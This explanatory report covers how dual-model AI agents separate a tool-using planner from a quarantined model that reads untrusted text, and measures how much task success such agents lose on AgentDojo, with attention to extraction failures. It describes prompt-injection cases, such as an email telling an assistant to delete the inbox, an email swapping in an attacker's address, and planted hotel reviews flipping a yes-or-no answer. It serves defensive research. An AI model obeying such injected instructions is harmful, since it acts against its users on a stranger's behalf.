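# Structured-extraction failures in dual-model AI agents

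## How a dual-model agent gets data from text it does not trust

A dual-model AI agent is a software assistant that splits its work between two language models so that hostile text cannot take control of it. One model, the planner, reads the user's request, decides the steps and calls tools such as an email client or a banking interface. The other, the quarantined model, reads the emails, web pages and files that strangers may have written. It has no tools and can only return values in a format the planner specifies, such as an address, a date, or a yes or no. Each request for such values is an extraction call.

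An extraction call can fail because the email does not contain the address or because the answer arrives in the wrong format. The planner must not read the email, so it cannot easily notice the failure or help fix it. Dual-model agents generally finish fewer of their users' tasks than unprotected agents do, but hardly anyone has measured how much of that gap comes from failed extraction calls.

### Prompt injection

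Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as though the user had written them. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) imagines an assistant called Marvin, whose user receives an email from a stranger telling Marvin to delete everything in the inbox. If Marvin is vulnerable, it starts deleting when the user asks for a summary of recent mail. The attack works because the request and the email reach the model as one stream of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data in that stream.

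Filters, special delimiters and extra training stop many attacks but can't guarantee protection. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Developers of dual-model agents assume that some injections will succeed, and limit what a model can do after it has read one.

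### Two models and a controller

Willison's 2023 proposal gives the tools to a "privileged" model, the planner, which takes its input from the user. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software with no language model, sits between them.

Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The planner issues a command to fetch it. The controller fetches the email, stores the text as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only that name. The planner then writes a prompt to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email text, sends the prompt to the quarantined model and stores the output as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planner issues a command to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary on the user's screen.

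The planner can pass `$VAR1` and `$VAR2` around but cannot see their contents. The system hides the summary as well as the email because an injection in the email can cause the quarantined model to copy the attacker's instructions into its summary. A planner that read the summary would then be reading those instructions while able to call tools. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and let the planner see it.

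In Dongol's formal treatment of the pattern, an attacker who fools the quarantined model with an injection can only corrupt its answer. That can still give the attacker considerable power, because the answer may be the address to which the agent is about to send a document.

### Finding Bob's address

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is the best-known system to build on the pattern. Its planner writes out the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a second-hand account of the system, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. With names and wording changed, the planner's program looks like this:

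```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined(
    "What is Bob's email address?", text=message, schema=EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Reminder",
           body="We are meeting tomorrow.")
```

The first line fetches the email and stores it. The second makes the extraction call, in which the interpreter sends the quarantined model a question, the text of the email and a type, `EmailStr`. This type allows only strings formatted as email addresses. If the extraction succeeds, the model returns a string such as `bob@example.com`, and the third line passes it to the email tool.

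The planner wrote all three lines before any of this happened. A planner in Willison's original pattern would make one call at a time and receive slightly more information as it went.

| Step | Stored out of the planner's sight | A planner that writes the whole program first sees | A planner that works call by call sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | nothing yet | the user's request and the available tools | the user's request and the available tools |
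| Fetching the email | the text of the email | no value | the name `message` |
| Extraction call | `bob@example.com` | no value | the name `address` |
| Sending the reminder | the sent email | no value | that the call has finished |

Designs differ in how much they reveal to the planner about hidden data. In *PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for protecting agents' long-term memory, the planner receives the same variable for a contact lookup whether or not the lookup found anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft agent whose planner can see more of the structure around the hidden values. In one trace, a user asks FIDES to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The channel names and messages are all hidden, but the planner fetches each channel's messages, gets an empty list for one of them,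 and adds Alice to that channel by its variable name. With a variable like *PerMIT*'s, the planner could not have seen that the result was empty.

The email might contain an instruction to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The program above would then run as planned but send the reminder to the wrong person. To guard against this, CaMeL's interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, lists two kinds of tag, one for a value's sources and one for the readers who may receive it. A calendar event's readers, for example, might be the user and the invitees. Since `address` derives from `message`, its tags include the email's untrusted origin, and a policy on `send_email` can require a trusted recipient or else ask the user for approval.

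This protection depends on a correct and complete policy for each tool, as Girrens and Wang (2026) observe in *SPA*. It also adds a second reason Bob might not get his reminder, because the policy can block the email even when the quarantined model finds the right address. Better extraction would not fix that loss of usefulness.

### Schemas, and why they come first

A schema describes the fields that an answer must have and the type of each. `EmailStr` is about as small as a schema gets. If the planner wanted to know more about Bob, it could write the following in JSON Schema, a widely used notation:

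```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "address": {"type": "string", "format": "email"},
    "phone":   {"type": "string"},
    "kind":    {"enum": ["work", "private", "unknown"]}
  },
  "required": ["address", "kind"]
}
```

The last line makes `address` and `kind` required and leaves `phone` optional. `kind` is an enumeration, a closed list of permitted values. An answer with an address, the kind "work" and no phone number fits the schema. An answer with the kind "office" or with no address does not. The address of Bob's colleague would also fit, because a schema restricts only the form of a value, not whether it is correct.

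If the email contains no address, the quarantined model has no truthful answer that fits the schema, because `address`, unlike `kind`, has no "unknown" option. To allow one, the designer has to let the schema accept an insufficiency report, a statement that the text does not contain the requested information.

The planner has to settle the schema before either model has read the email. To fit the schema to the text, it would need to see the text or a free-form description of it from the quarantined model, and either would expose the planner, which has the tools, to the attacker's words. The rest of the plan also depends on the schema, most plainly in Girrens and Wang's agent, SPA. Its planner runs once per user request and produces the complete plan, in which every extraction step has its own schema and later steps refer to the resulting fields by name. If the planner did not include a field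 for a phone number, no later step can use one. FIDES is a little more flexible because its planner can choose a second schema after the first call returns, though it has usually learned only the name of a variable from that call.

A schema is therefore a prediction of what the text will contain. Bob's email might give an old address and a new one, write the address as "bob at example dot com", or say that he can be reached "at the usual place". A human assistant would look at the email and adjust, but the planner has already specified a single string in the form of an email address.

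Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's suggestion that a smaller model could serve as the quarantined one, since parsing data is probably easier than planning and writing code. That is plausible for a tidy email containing one address, but much less obvious when the text does not match the planner's prediction. The quarantined model then has to infer what output the planner would have specified, and it cannot query the planner.

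Costa and colleagues instruct the planner to ask for exactly one piece of information in each extraction call and to state the expected type. Smaller questions are easier to answer, but filling four tool arguments from the text then takes four calls.

### Passing an answer on, or revealing it

Bob's address goes from the quarantined model to the email tool, and the planner never needs to read it. Many useful tasks have this form. For example, FIDES can summarise the user's three latest emails and post the summary to Slack by passing it as a variable.

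In other tasks, the planner's next step depends on what the untrusted text says. In one example from Costa and colleagues, the agent must read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner makes an extraction call whose answer must be true or false, then uses a separate tool to reveal that one value to itself. If the value is true, a second extraction call collects the meeting details, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading them.

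The answer's type limits how much information an attacker can send through it. A Boolean carries at most one bit. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, or about 1.6 bits for the three kinds of address above. A free string has no such limit and could contain new instructions. FIDES records each value's type alongside its security label, so a policy can accept a Boolean from an untrusted email where it would refuse a string.

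Even a single bit can decide what the agent does. In another FIDES trace, the user asks for a hotel booking if the hotel's rating is above 4. The planner makes three extraction calls, reveals only the last answer, `true`, and books the room. A hotel owner who could plant an injection in the reviews would only need to make that answer `true` to get the booking. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) raise a related objection to the exemption for small values. They argue that, on any given run, an observer cannot tell an intended, harmless release from a real leak. They still call the choice defensible, and note that the FIDES evaluation did not use the exemption.

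SPA can act on an answer without revealing it to the planner. Its plans may contain conditions, such as whether a rating exceeds 4 or whether a field exists, which the interpreter evaluates to pick a branch. The planner must write both branches in advance, which rules out tasks where the text determines what needs to be done. SPA also treats every step inside a branch as no more trustworthy than the value that selected it, so when the branch depends on an untrusted email, SPA's policy may forbid the action the branch was meant to carry out.

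### AgentDojo and the measurement of utility

Most published figures on how much these designs reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024. It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (40 in an office workspace with email, calendar and files, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking). Each task has a request in plain language and an environment of invented data, which the agent can read and change through tools. When the agent stops, a short program written for that task checks the final answer and the state of the environment, and returns solved or not solved. AgentDojo uses these programs instead of a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. It also pairs the user tasks with attackers' goals, which gives 629 security tests.

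Utility is the share of user tasks that an agent completes. Unless an attack is part of the experiment, the figure refers to runs without one. Utility loss is the difference between two agents on the same tasks with the same underlying model:

*utility loss = utility of the unprotected agent − utility of the dual-model agent*

One task accounts for about 1 percentage point of the result across the whole benchmark and 6.25 points in banking alone, so small differences within a single setting mean little.

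Each task is scored all or nothing. An agent that extracts Bob's address incorrectly gets the same zero as one whose policy blocks the email or whose planner calls the wrong tool, and only the record of the run shows which of these happened. The score can also overstate what an agent can read. Costa and colleagues tested a version of their agent that could not read hidden values, and it still solved some tasks that require reading them. When asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it could not see the descriptions of the user's bank transactions. Only one transaction was dated 1 January, so the agent reported that amount, and AgentDojo marked the task as solved.

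The same researchers sorted the benchmark's 97 tasks by what the planner needs from untrusted text. Converted from percentages to counts, their results show 26 tasks in which no model has to read any untrusted text. In another 51, as with Bob's reminder, the sequence of tool calls is the same whatever the text contains, but the quarantined model has to read the text and supply a value. In the remaining 20, the planner itself needs information from the text before it can continue. Sometimes this is a yes or no, and sometimes it is much more than a schema could hold, as when a user asks the planner to carry out the instructions in a file. Travel booking relies most on the quarantined model, with 18 of its 20 tasks in the group of 51.

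## The ways an extraction call can fail, and how single failures add up

Suppose Bob has sent the email below, and the user asks the agent to write to Bob's new address and confirm how many people the room is for.

> I have left Oldfirm, so bob@oldfirm.example stops working on Friday. Please use bob@newfirm.example instead. Carol (carol@newfirm.example) has booked the room for twelve of us. My new phone hasn't arrived yet. Bob

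The planner can't see any of this. It makes an extraction call with a schema that requires two fields, `address` (an email address) and `people` (a whole number). The quarantined model can return `null` for either field to report that it doesn't have enough information. The right answer is `{"address": "bob@newfirm.example", "people": 12}`, but the model might return something else.

| Failure | Example | What a schema check does |
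|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | `{"address": "bob@newfirm.example" "people": 12}`, with no comma between the fields | rejects it |
| Truncated output | `{"address": "bob@newf` | rejects it |
| Refusal | "I can't share personal contact details." | rejects it |
| Missing field | `{"address": "bob@newfirm.example"}` | rejects it |
| Wrong type | `"people": "a dozen"` | rejects it |
| Extra or renamed field | `"email"` in place of `"address"` | rejects a renamed required field, may ignore an extra one |
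| Correct insufficiency report | `null` for Bob's phone number, if the planner had asked for that too | accepts it |
| False insufficiency report | `"address": null` | accepts it |
| Valid but wrong value | `"address": "bob@oldfirm.example"` | accepts it |

An answer that breaks the schema is a format failure, which ordinary software can detect without understanding the email. Returning Bob's old address is a content failure, because the address fits the schema but is wrong. Returning `null` when the email plainly gives an address is also a content failure. If the planner requests a phone number that the email doesn't contain, the quarantined model correctly returns `null`, but the user's task may still fail.

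### Answers that break the schema

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, collected 3,997 answers from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The prompt stated the schema, but nothing else enforced it. Of these answers, 1,126 failed the check, though almost none had missing fields or wrong types. In 681 cases, the strict parser failed because the model had wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence, the backticks that mark a block of code. Another 263 answers failed mainly because a text value was longer than the schema allowed, and 126 because an identifier did not match a required pattern. In 38 of the remaining 56, the model had returned a copy of the schema instead of an answer.

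Code fences are easy to remove. When Verma removed them from the 681 fenced answers, 327 passed. The other 354 also broke the schema, nearly always because a text was too long. The parser's original error message had not included this second failure. One answer can therefore contain two failures, and a log will show only the first one the software detects.

Whether an extraction call fails depends on the checker as well as the model. Pydantic, the Python library that Verma used, by default converts the string `"12"` to the number 12 and ignores extra fields. A stricter checker would reject both. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), a test of extraction from synthetic office emails, calls the string-for-number case a "coercible mismatch" and gives it partial credit. It gives no credit for a value like "a dozen", which simple conversion can't turn into a number.

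Renamed fields can often be repaired too. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to extract experimental results from scientific papers on cold spraying, a way of building up metal parts from powder. The schema had 144 fields, and the model sometimes returned names like `Laser_PWR_Value` instead of `Laser_Power_Value`. Matching the unexpected names to the missing ones by similar spelling repaired the output for 36 papers. The controller in a dual-model agent could make the same repair without showing the planner anything.

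Price and colleagues found unparseable output most often among the longest responses, some of which had hit the output limit and stopped partway. A few replies contained only pleasantries and no data. Small models can also repeat themselves endlessly. In a study of clinical notes, *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), this repetition accounted for most of the answers in which software could find no structured object.

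### Answers that fit the schema and are wrong

Content failures appear to be much more common than format failures, at least with capable models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every returned value with a verified answer. On text records, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were correct. Across all the models, the share of correct values ranged from 69.3% to 83.0%.

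These figures somewhat overstate the harm. Singh and colleagues, who work for the vendor JigsawStack, required exact matches, so "United States" scored zero when the answer key had "American", and so did correct list items in the wrong order. Their questions also often required combining facts from two passages, which is harder than finding an address in an email. But Bob's address does need to match exactly, because a nearly correct address is useless for sending him an email.

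*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from documents, distinguishes between a value, an explicit `null` and an absent field. Leaving out a value that the document contains is an omission, and filling a field that should be `null` is a hallucination. In an agent, an omitted address probably stops the message to Bob, whereas an invented one sends it to a stranger or to nobody.

Price and colleagues point out that an absent field can mean either that the paper did not report the value or that the model missed it. Requiring an explicit `null` helps a little, because the model must then at least mark the value as absent from the text. The `null` can still be wrong, and the planner cannot check it.

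### Failures that the planner causes

The quarantined model can also fail because it got a bad request. If the planner asks only for "the email address" and Bob's email contains three, the model has to guess. If the email has no phone number but the schema requires one and does not permit `null`, the model can satisfy the schema only by making one up. And if the planner passes the text of a calendar entry instead of the email, the model can correctly return `null` for that text even if the email contains the requested information.

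All of these can look like the quarantined model's own mistakes. A log entry with a `null` address doesn't show whether the model overlooked the address or never received it. One test is whether a careful person, given exactly what the quarantined model received (the question, the text and the schema), can supply the value the task needs. If so, the quarantined model is at fault; otherwise the fault lies upstream, and a better quarantined model would not have helped.

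Some of the failures in Verma's data came from the schema. One schema required identifiers to begin with a lowercase letter, but one item was a building known by its street address. A GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but breaks the rule because it starts with a digit. An identifier such as `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the request included no instructions for adapting the name. Another rule was missing from the initial prompt, so models could learn of it only from an error message after breaking it. GPT-4o-mini failed to complete one of its 70 runs because it used up all its retries on that rule.

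Length limits caused more failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 28 of 178 attempts, and 18 of those failures were texts that exceeded a limit, mostly by a small margin, such as 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. When Verma rechecked the same 178 answers against a schema with higher limits, only 10 failed. Verma advises measuring how long answers tend to be before setting a limit. A planner that must write its schema before anyone has read the text can't do that, so it should probably set no limit unless the receiving tool needs one.

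Costa and colleagues inspected failed runs of FIDES, a dual-model agent, by hand. They found that planners confused variable names and used the quarantined model inconsistently, even when they were able to use it correctly. Their instructions forbid the planner to invent variable names, access a field inside a returned variable, or replace the quarantined model's output with its own reasoning, which suggests that they had seen or expected these errors. If the planner discards a correct answer, the task can fail even though the extraction call succeeded.

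Sometimes information is lost before it reaches either model. Price and colleagues converted each paper to plain text before extraction, which lost the data in the figures. They hand-labelled 69 papers where this seemed likely, which added 554 experiments to their dataset. An agent would have the same problem if Bob's new address appeared only in an image at the bottom of his email.

### How failures add up

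Let *q* be the probability that one extraction call fails, and suppose that a task needs *k* calls to succeed. If the calls fail independently and the agent never recovers from a failure, all *k* succeed with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. The task therefore fails with probability

*P*(task fails) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

When each call fails with probability *q* = 2% and a task needs *k* = 5 calls, 9.6% of tasks fail (1 − 0.98⁵), even though a 2% failure rate sounds negligible for one call.

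| Failure rate per call | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

When the failure rate per call, *q*, is small, the chance that a task with *k* calls fails is close to *k* times *q*. To fail no more than 5% of five-call tasks, an agent needs a *q* of about 1%. This rate has to include content failures, so an agent that returns well-formed answers 99.9% of the time but correct ones only 95% of the time belongs in the 5% row.

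Real calls don't all have the same *q*. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of extraction from ultrasound reports, a 20-billion-parameter open model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, and did worse on free text and categories. If we again assume independence, the success probabilities multiply, so a task that needed one date and one number at those rates would fail 1 − 0.973 × 0.927 = 9.8% of the time.

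Calls often don't fail independently. Five calls may all read the same badly forwarded email, or the planner may have misinterpreted the task and sent five bad questions. A model may also make the same error on every call. In Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 put all 475 of its first answers inside code fences, so its first-attempt *q* was 100% with a strict parser and far lower with a tolerant one. In the 24 cases where Haiku ran out of retries, the same field was too long on every attempt.

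When failures cluster like this, fewer tasks fail for the same average *q*. If 90% of emails are tidy and never cause a failure, while each call on the other 10% fails with probability 20%, the average is still 2%. But the probability that at least one of five calls on an email fails is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 6.7%. If the five calls always succeeded or failed together, it would be 2%. No pattern of failures can push it above 10%, the sum of the five separate rates. The independent estimate of 9.6% is therefore close to the worst case, and using it to explain an agent's measured loss is likely to overstate the share due to extraction.

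Failures often cluster because one call depends on another. If one call picks out the email about a meeting and the next reads the time from it, choosing the wrong email almost guarantees a wrong time. The second mistake does no further harm, because the first had already made the task fail.

### Five small calls or one large one

A planner that needs five values can request them in five calls or in one. FIDES requests one value per call, for simplicity.

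Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of a format failure and each value a 1% chance of being wrong. Five separate calls have five chances to fail in each way, so the task fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. One five-field call has one chance of a format failure and five chances of a wrong value, so the task fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. With the same accuracy per value, the five-field call is less likely to fail than the separate calls until its format failure rate reaches about 4.9%.

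It may well reach that, given what Price and colleagues saw with long outputs. Accuracy per value could also fall when the model has to answer five questions at once. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of individual values right but only 48.6% of whole answers. Errors therefore accumulate quickly within one object, but we can't tell from this result whether separate calls would have done better, because the researchers did not also ask for the same values one at a time.

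Separate calls can also return values that don't belong together, which the arithmetic doesn't account for. One call might return Bob's address and the next Carol's phone number, both of which appear in the text. A single large answer can have the same problem. The model that Price and colleagues used reported twelve experiments from a paper with six, because it split each sample's strength and hardness measurements into separate records. The numbers were all correct, but the records no longer showed which measurements came from the same sample.

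When a task needs all five values, the main reason to use separate calls is that if one fails, the agent can repeat only that call and keep the other four answers.

### Measuring the share that extraction explains

Counting the error messages in an agent's logs can overestimate or underestimate how much utility the agent loses to extraction.

The error count overstates the problem because agents recover from many failures. In Verma's study, 28.2% of attempts failed, yet 948 of the 973 runs finished, since the software sent most failed answers back for another try. The count also misses some failures, because a wrong value that fits the schema raises no error. Verma did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of those 948 runs may have finished with wrong values. Tenckhoff and colleagues found that some prompting methods made weaker models follow the required format more reliably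 but also produce more wrong values, which would look like an improvement to an engineer who watched only the error count.

A failed extraction does not always lower an agent's score. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill like last month's, and Costa and colleagues note that without the bill's details, the correct behaviour is to do nothing. An agent therefore passes this task if it stops because its extraction call failed.

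A better definition is counterfactual. Run the dual-model agent on a set of tasks and record its utility. Then run it on the same tasks again, but replace each of the quarantined model's answers with a correct one and leave everything else alone. The gain is the utility lost to extraction, and its share of the agent's whole utility loss is

*extraction share = (utility with correct answers − utility of the dual-model agent) ÷ utility loss*

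Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unprotected agent completes 80% of tasks and the dual-model agent completes 60%. If replacing the extraction outputs with correct answers raises the dual-model agent to 65%, extraction failures account for 5 of the 20 percentage points lost, or a quarter.

An answer is "correct" here if it correctly answers the question the planner actually asked, in the schema the planner supplied. If no such answer exists, as when the schema requires a phone number that the email doesn't contain, the original output has to stay. A further run can also repair the planner's questions, schemas and choices of variable. If utility rose from 65% to 71% in that run, those 6 points would be the utility lost to extraction failures that the planner caused. Without this second step, a researcher could easily attribute the planner's mistakes to the quarantined model, or the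 quarantined model's mistakes to the planner.

The experiment is feasible on AgentDojo, where a researcher can look up the right values. It is easiest with a planner that writes its whole program in advance. A planner that works call by call may take a new path after a correct answer and make calls that nobody has prepared replies for.

The gains from separate repairs may not add up to the whole loss. For example, if the quarantined model returns Bob's old address and a policy would have blocked the message anyway, neither correcting the address nor relaxing the policy helps on its own. The share can also exceed 100%, because perfect answers remove misreadings of emails that both agents would have made. To isolate the effect of the quarantine, a researcher could instead substitute the values that the unprotected agent would have extracted with the full conversation in view.

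The gain also has to stand out from ordinary variation between runs. Costa and colleagues report a banking utility of 65.0%, plus or minus 10.8 points, over five runs of FIDES with GPT-4o and no policy checks. Detecting a five-point gain from better extraction there would take many more runs.

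## How much utility dual-model agents lose on AgentDojo

The most detailed measurements come from FIDES, Microsoft's dual-model agent. In 2025, Costa and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's tasks alongside an ordinary agent that used the same language model and read everything itself. They ran both agents with and without policy checks, so the utility lost by hiding text from the planner can be separated from the utility lost by blocking its actions. They did not measure how much of the first loss comes from failed extraction calls, but several of their results put limits on that share.

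### The FIDES experiment

A FIDES planner extracts one value per call to a tool named `query_llm`. It supplies a question, the variables that contain the text, and an expected output type such as string, integer or Boolean.

In the full design, constrained decoding guarantees that the reply has the requested type. Costa and colleagues left it out of the AgentDojo runs because they found it unnecessary for most of the tasks, so the output type was only an instruction that the quarantined model could fail to follow. Girrens and Wang's agent, SPA, uses the model's API to enforce each step's schema on every reply.

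The planner can also use its tool for revealing values to open a variable and read the whole text. With policy checks on, a planner that opens untrusted text can no longer take many actions. With the checks off, it faces no such restriction, so it can read the text itself when an extraction call fails, which a strict dual-model agent cannot do. GPT-4o evidently used this tool. In the runs with checks off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent, and Costa and colleagues explain that nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables and carrying on. An agent that could never open them would probably have lost more utility than FIDES did.

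The same model acted as both planner and quarantined model, first OpenAI's GPT-4o and then its reasoning model o1. Each score is an average over five runs. Both models are now several generations old, so the exact scores are of historical interest.

### Results without policy checks

With policy checks off, FIDES's task completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's when both used GPT-4o. With o1, the gap was 6.3 points (6.4 using the rounded averages below).

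| Setting | Tasks | Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Ordinary agent, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 75.0% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 65.0% | 96.2% | 78.8% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 63.8% | 87.6% | 79.0% |
| Average of the four settings | | 84.3% | 60.6% | 84.0% | 77.6% |

These averages give the 16 banking tasks as much weight as the 40 workspace tasks. If every task counts equally, the gap is 20.8 points with GPT-4o and 3.1 with o1, or about three tasks out of 97. The o1 gap is a net figure, because FIDES completed about six fewer tasks than the ordinary agent in travel, banking and Slack combined, and three more in workspace.

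Oddly, FIDES does better than the ordinary agent on workspace tasks, even though its planner can see less of the text. The prompt may be part of the reason, because Costa and colleagues tuned FIDES's instructions by hand on workspace tasks and then reused them in the other settings, so they should help most in workspace. Chance may also have contributed, since the spread across the five workspace runs was 6.3 points for FIDES and 3.2 for the ordinary agent.

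Banking and Slack lost more utility than travel with both models, and workspace lost least. This suggests that failed extraction calls did not cause most of the loss. If they had, travel should have lost most, because 18 of its 20 tasks need extraction but have a fixed sequence of steps. Only 6 banking tasks and 8 Slack tasks are like this. Another 7 in banking and 9 in Slack are data-dependent, meaning that the planner itself needs information from the text. Workspace has 19 extraction tasks and only 2 data-dependent ones.

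This pattern suggests that FIDES had more trouble with tasks where the text determines the plan than with tasks that only need a value from the text. However, four settings are limited evidence, and the ordinary agent was nearly perfect in banking, so a larger drop was possible there. Costa and colleagues assigned these classes by hand, and their list of task numbers differs from their percentages by a task or two. A failed extraction call can cause tasks in either class to fail, because a planner often gets the information it needs through such a call.

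### An agent that cannot read

One version of the agent had neither a quarantined model nor the tool for opening variables, so it could not read hidden values. With GPT-4o, it still averaged 46.5%, helped by lucky guesses and gaps in the benchmark's checks. Adding the quarantined model and the tool raised the average by only 14.1 points.

With o1, the version that could not read averaged 18.1%, and the version that could read scored about 59 points higher. The paper's discussion says the version that could not read did well with o1, but the results table contradicts this.

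Those runs used no quarantined model, so the fall from 46.5% to 18.1% must come from the planner. It was told to halt if it needed to inspect hidden data, and o1 was probably better at obeying that instruction where GPT-4o guessed. By contrast, FIDES improved by 17 points when both its models were changed from GPT-4o to o1. Costa and colleagues attribute this to o1's better grasp of how to use FIDES's tools, which is a planner's skill, but better reading by the quarantined model may also have helped. Pairing an o1 planner with a GPT-4o quarantined model, and then the reverse, would show how much each contributed.

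### The cost of policy checks

Policy checks lower utility further, and they cost the better model more.

| Average of the four settings | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES lost 23.7 points of utility when its planner could no longer see untrusted text by default, and another 10.6 when policy checks were turned on. With o1, the first loss shrank to 6.3 points and the second grew to 16.8. Policy checks can only block tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed, and with o1 there were more of those. Even perfect extraction could have done little to reduce the loss from the checks, which was the larger of the two with o1.

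The reason to accept these losses is that an ordinary agent does worse under the same policies. It reads untrusted text early, and the policies then block most of its actions. As the last row shows, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than that agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Costa and colleagues reviewed all the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and policy checks on. They write that most of these failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file exposes the planner to untrusted text, and the policy then blocks the payment or the change to the user's details.

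Costa and colleagues attribute the other failures to the planner. In one Slack task, it fetched the list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, and the call brought in untrusted data that restricted its later actions. Other tasks failed because of the confused variable names mentioned earlier. For the runs without policy checks, they point to the planner's inconsistent use of the quarantined model.

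A task whose log shows a policy block might have failed even without the policy. Half of the GPT-4o runs failed with checks on, but turning the checks on lowered utility by only 10.6 points. If most of the failures were policy blocks, many of the blocked tasks would have failed anyway, perhaps because of a confused variable or a bad extraction.

A completed task can also be misleading, because it may count as solved without any extraction call. In one such case, a banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner saw the amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password.

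Costa and colleagues don't mention missing fields, wrong types or any other schema failure in this inspection. They examined every failed task, so they would probably have noticed if such failures had ruined a large share of the tasks. This is some evidence that format failures were uncommon, but only for requests as small as those in FIDES. An answer with a single value has no fields to omit or rename, and almost any reply is a valid string.

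For content failures, the absence of a mention is much weaker evidence. Suppose the planner asks for the date of a meeting and the quarantined model returns the date of the email. The planner passes the variable to the calendar tool, and the log shows an entry on the wrong day. An inspector who didn't compare the stored value with the email could easily classify this as an incorrect tool call. Some format failures could be misclassified in the same way. With constrained decoding off, the model might answer a request for a number with a sentence, which could cause no visible error until a tool received it.

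Costa and colleagues also give no counts from their inspection, so the sizes of even the classes they name are unknown. The inspection covers the runs with policy checks on, so a block may have ended some tasks before a bad value could do any damage.

### How much extraction failures could cost

With o1, FIDES failed 22.4% of its runs and the ordinary agent failed 16.1%. Extraction failures could account for more than this 6.3-point gap, because the gap is the net of tasks lost and tasks gained. For example, FIDES might have failed 16.3 points' worth of tasks that the ordinary agent solved, and solved 10 points' worth that the ordinary agent failed. Extraction failures could then explain all 16.3 points. The workspace results show that FIDES does gain tasks as well as lose them.

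The total failure rate sets an upper limit on the utility lost to extraction failures. An agent that completes 77.6% of its tasks could gain at most 22.4 percentage points if every extraction call returned a correct answer. With GPT-4o, the limit is 39.4 points. The real losses are almost certainly smaller, because some tasks need no untrusted text and some failures are plainly the planner's. The published results don't show how much smaller.

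The limit applies only to lost utility in FIDES as Costa and colleagues tested it, with a planner that could open variables. A wrong value does not lower the score if the task passes for some other reason, although it might matter a great deal to a user.

### FIDES with newer models

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reran FIDES with newer models and changed it so that an action that breaks a policy needs a person's approval. They counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed the person would say yes, without involving real people. A score with unlimited approvals therefore excludes the utility lost to policies, while a score with no approvals includes all of that loss.

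| Model | Ordinary agent, unlimited approvals | FIDES, unlimited approvals | FIDES, no approvals | PRUDENTIA, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 56.3% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 64.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 75.7% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 78.9% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With unlimited approvals, FIDES scored higher than the ordinary agent with all three reasoning models, by 6.6 points with GPT-5. But FIDES with GPT-5 still failed 21.1% of the tasks, so extraction failures could account for a loss of up to 21.1 points. That limit is only slightly below the 22.4 points for o1, even though the net loss has become a gain.

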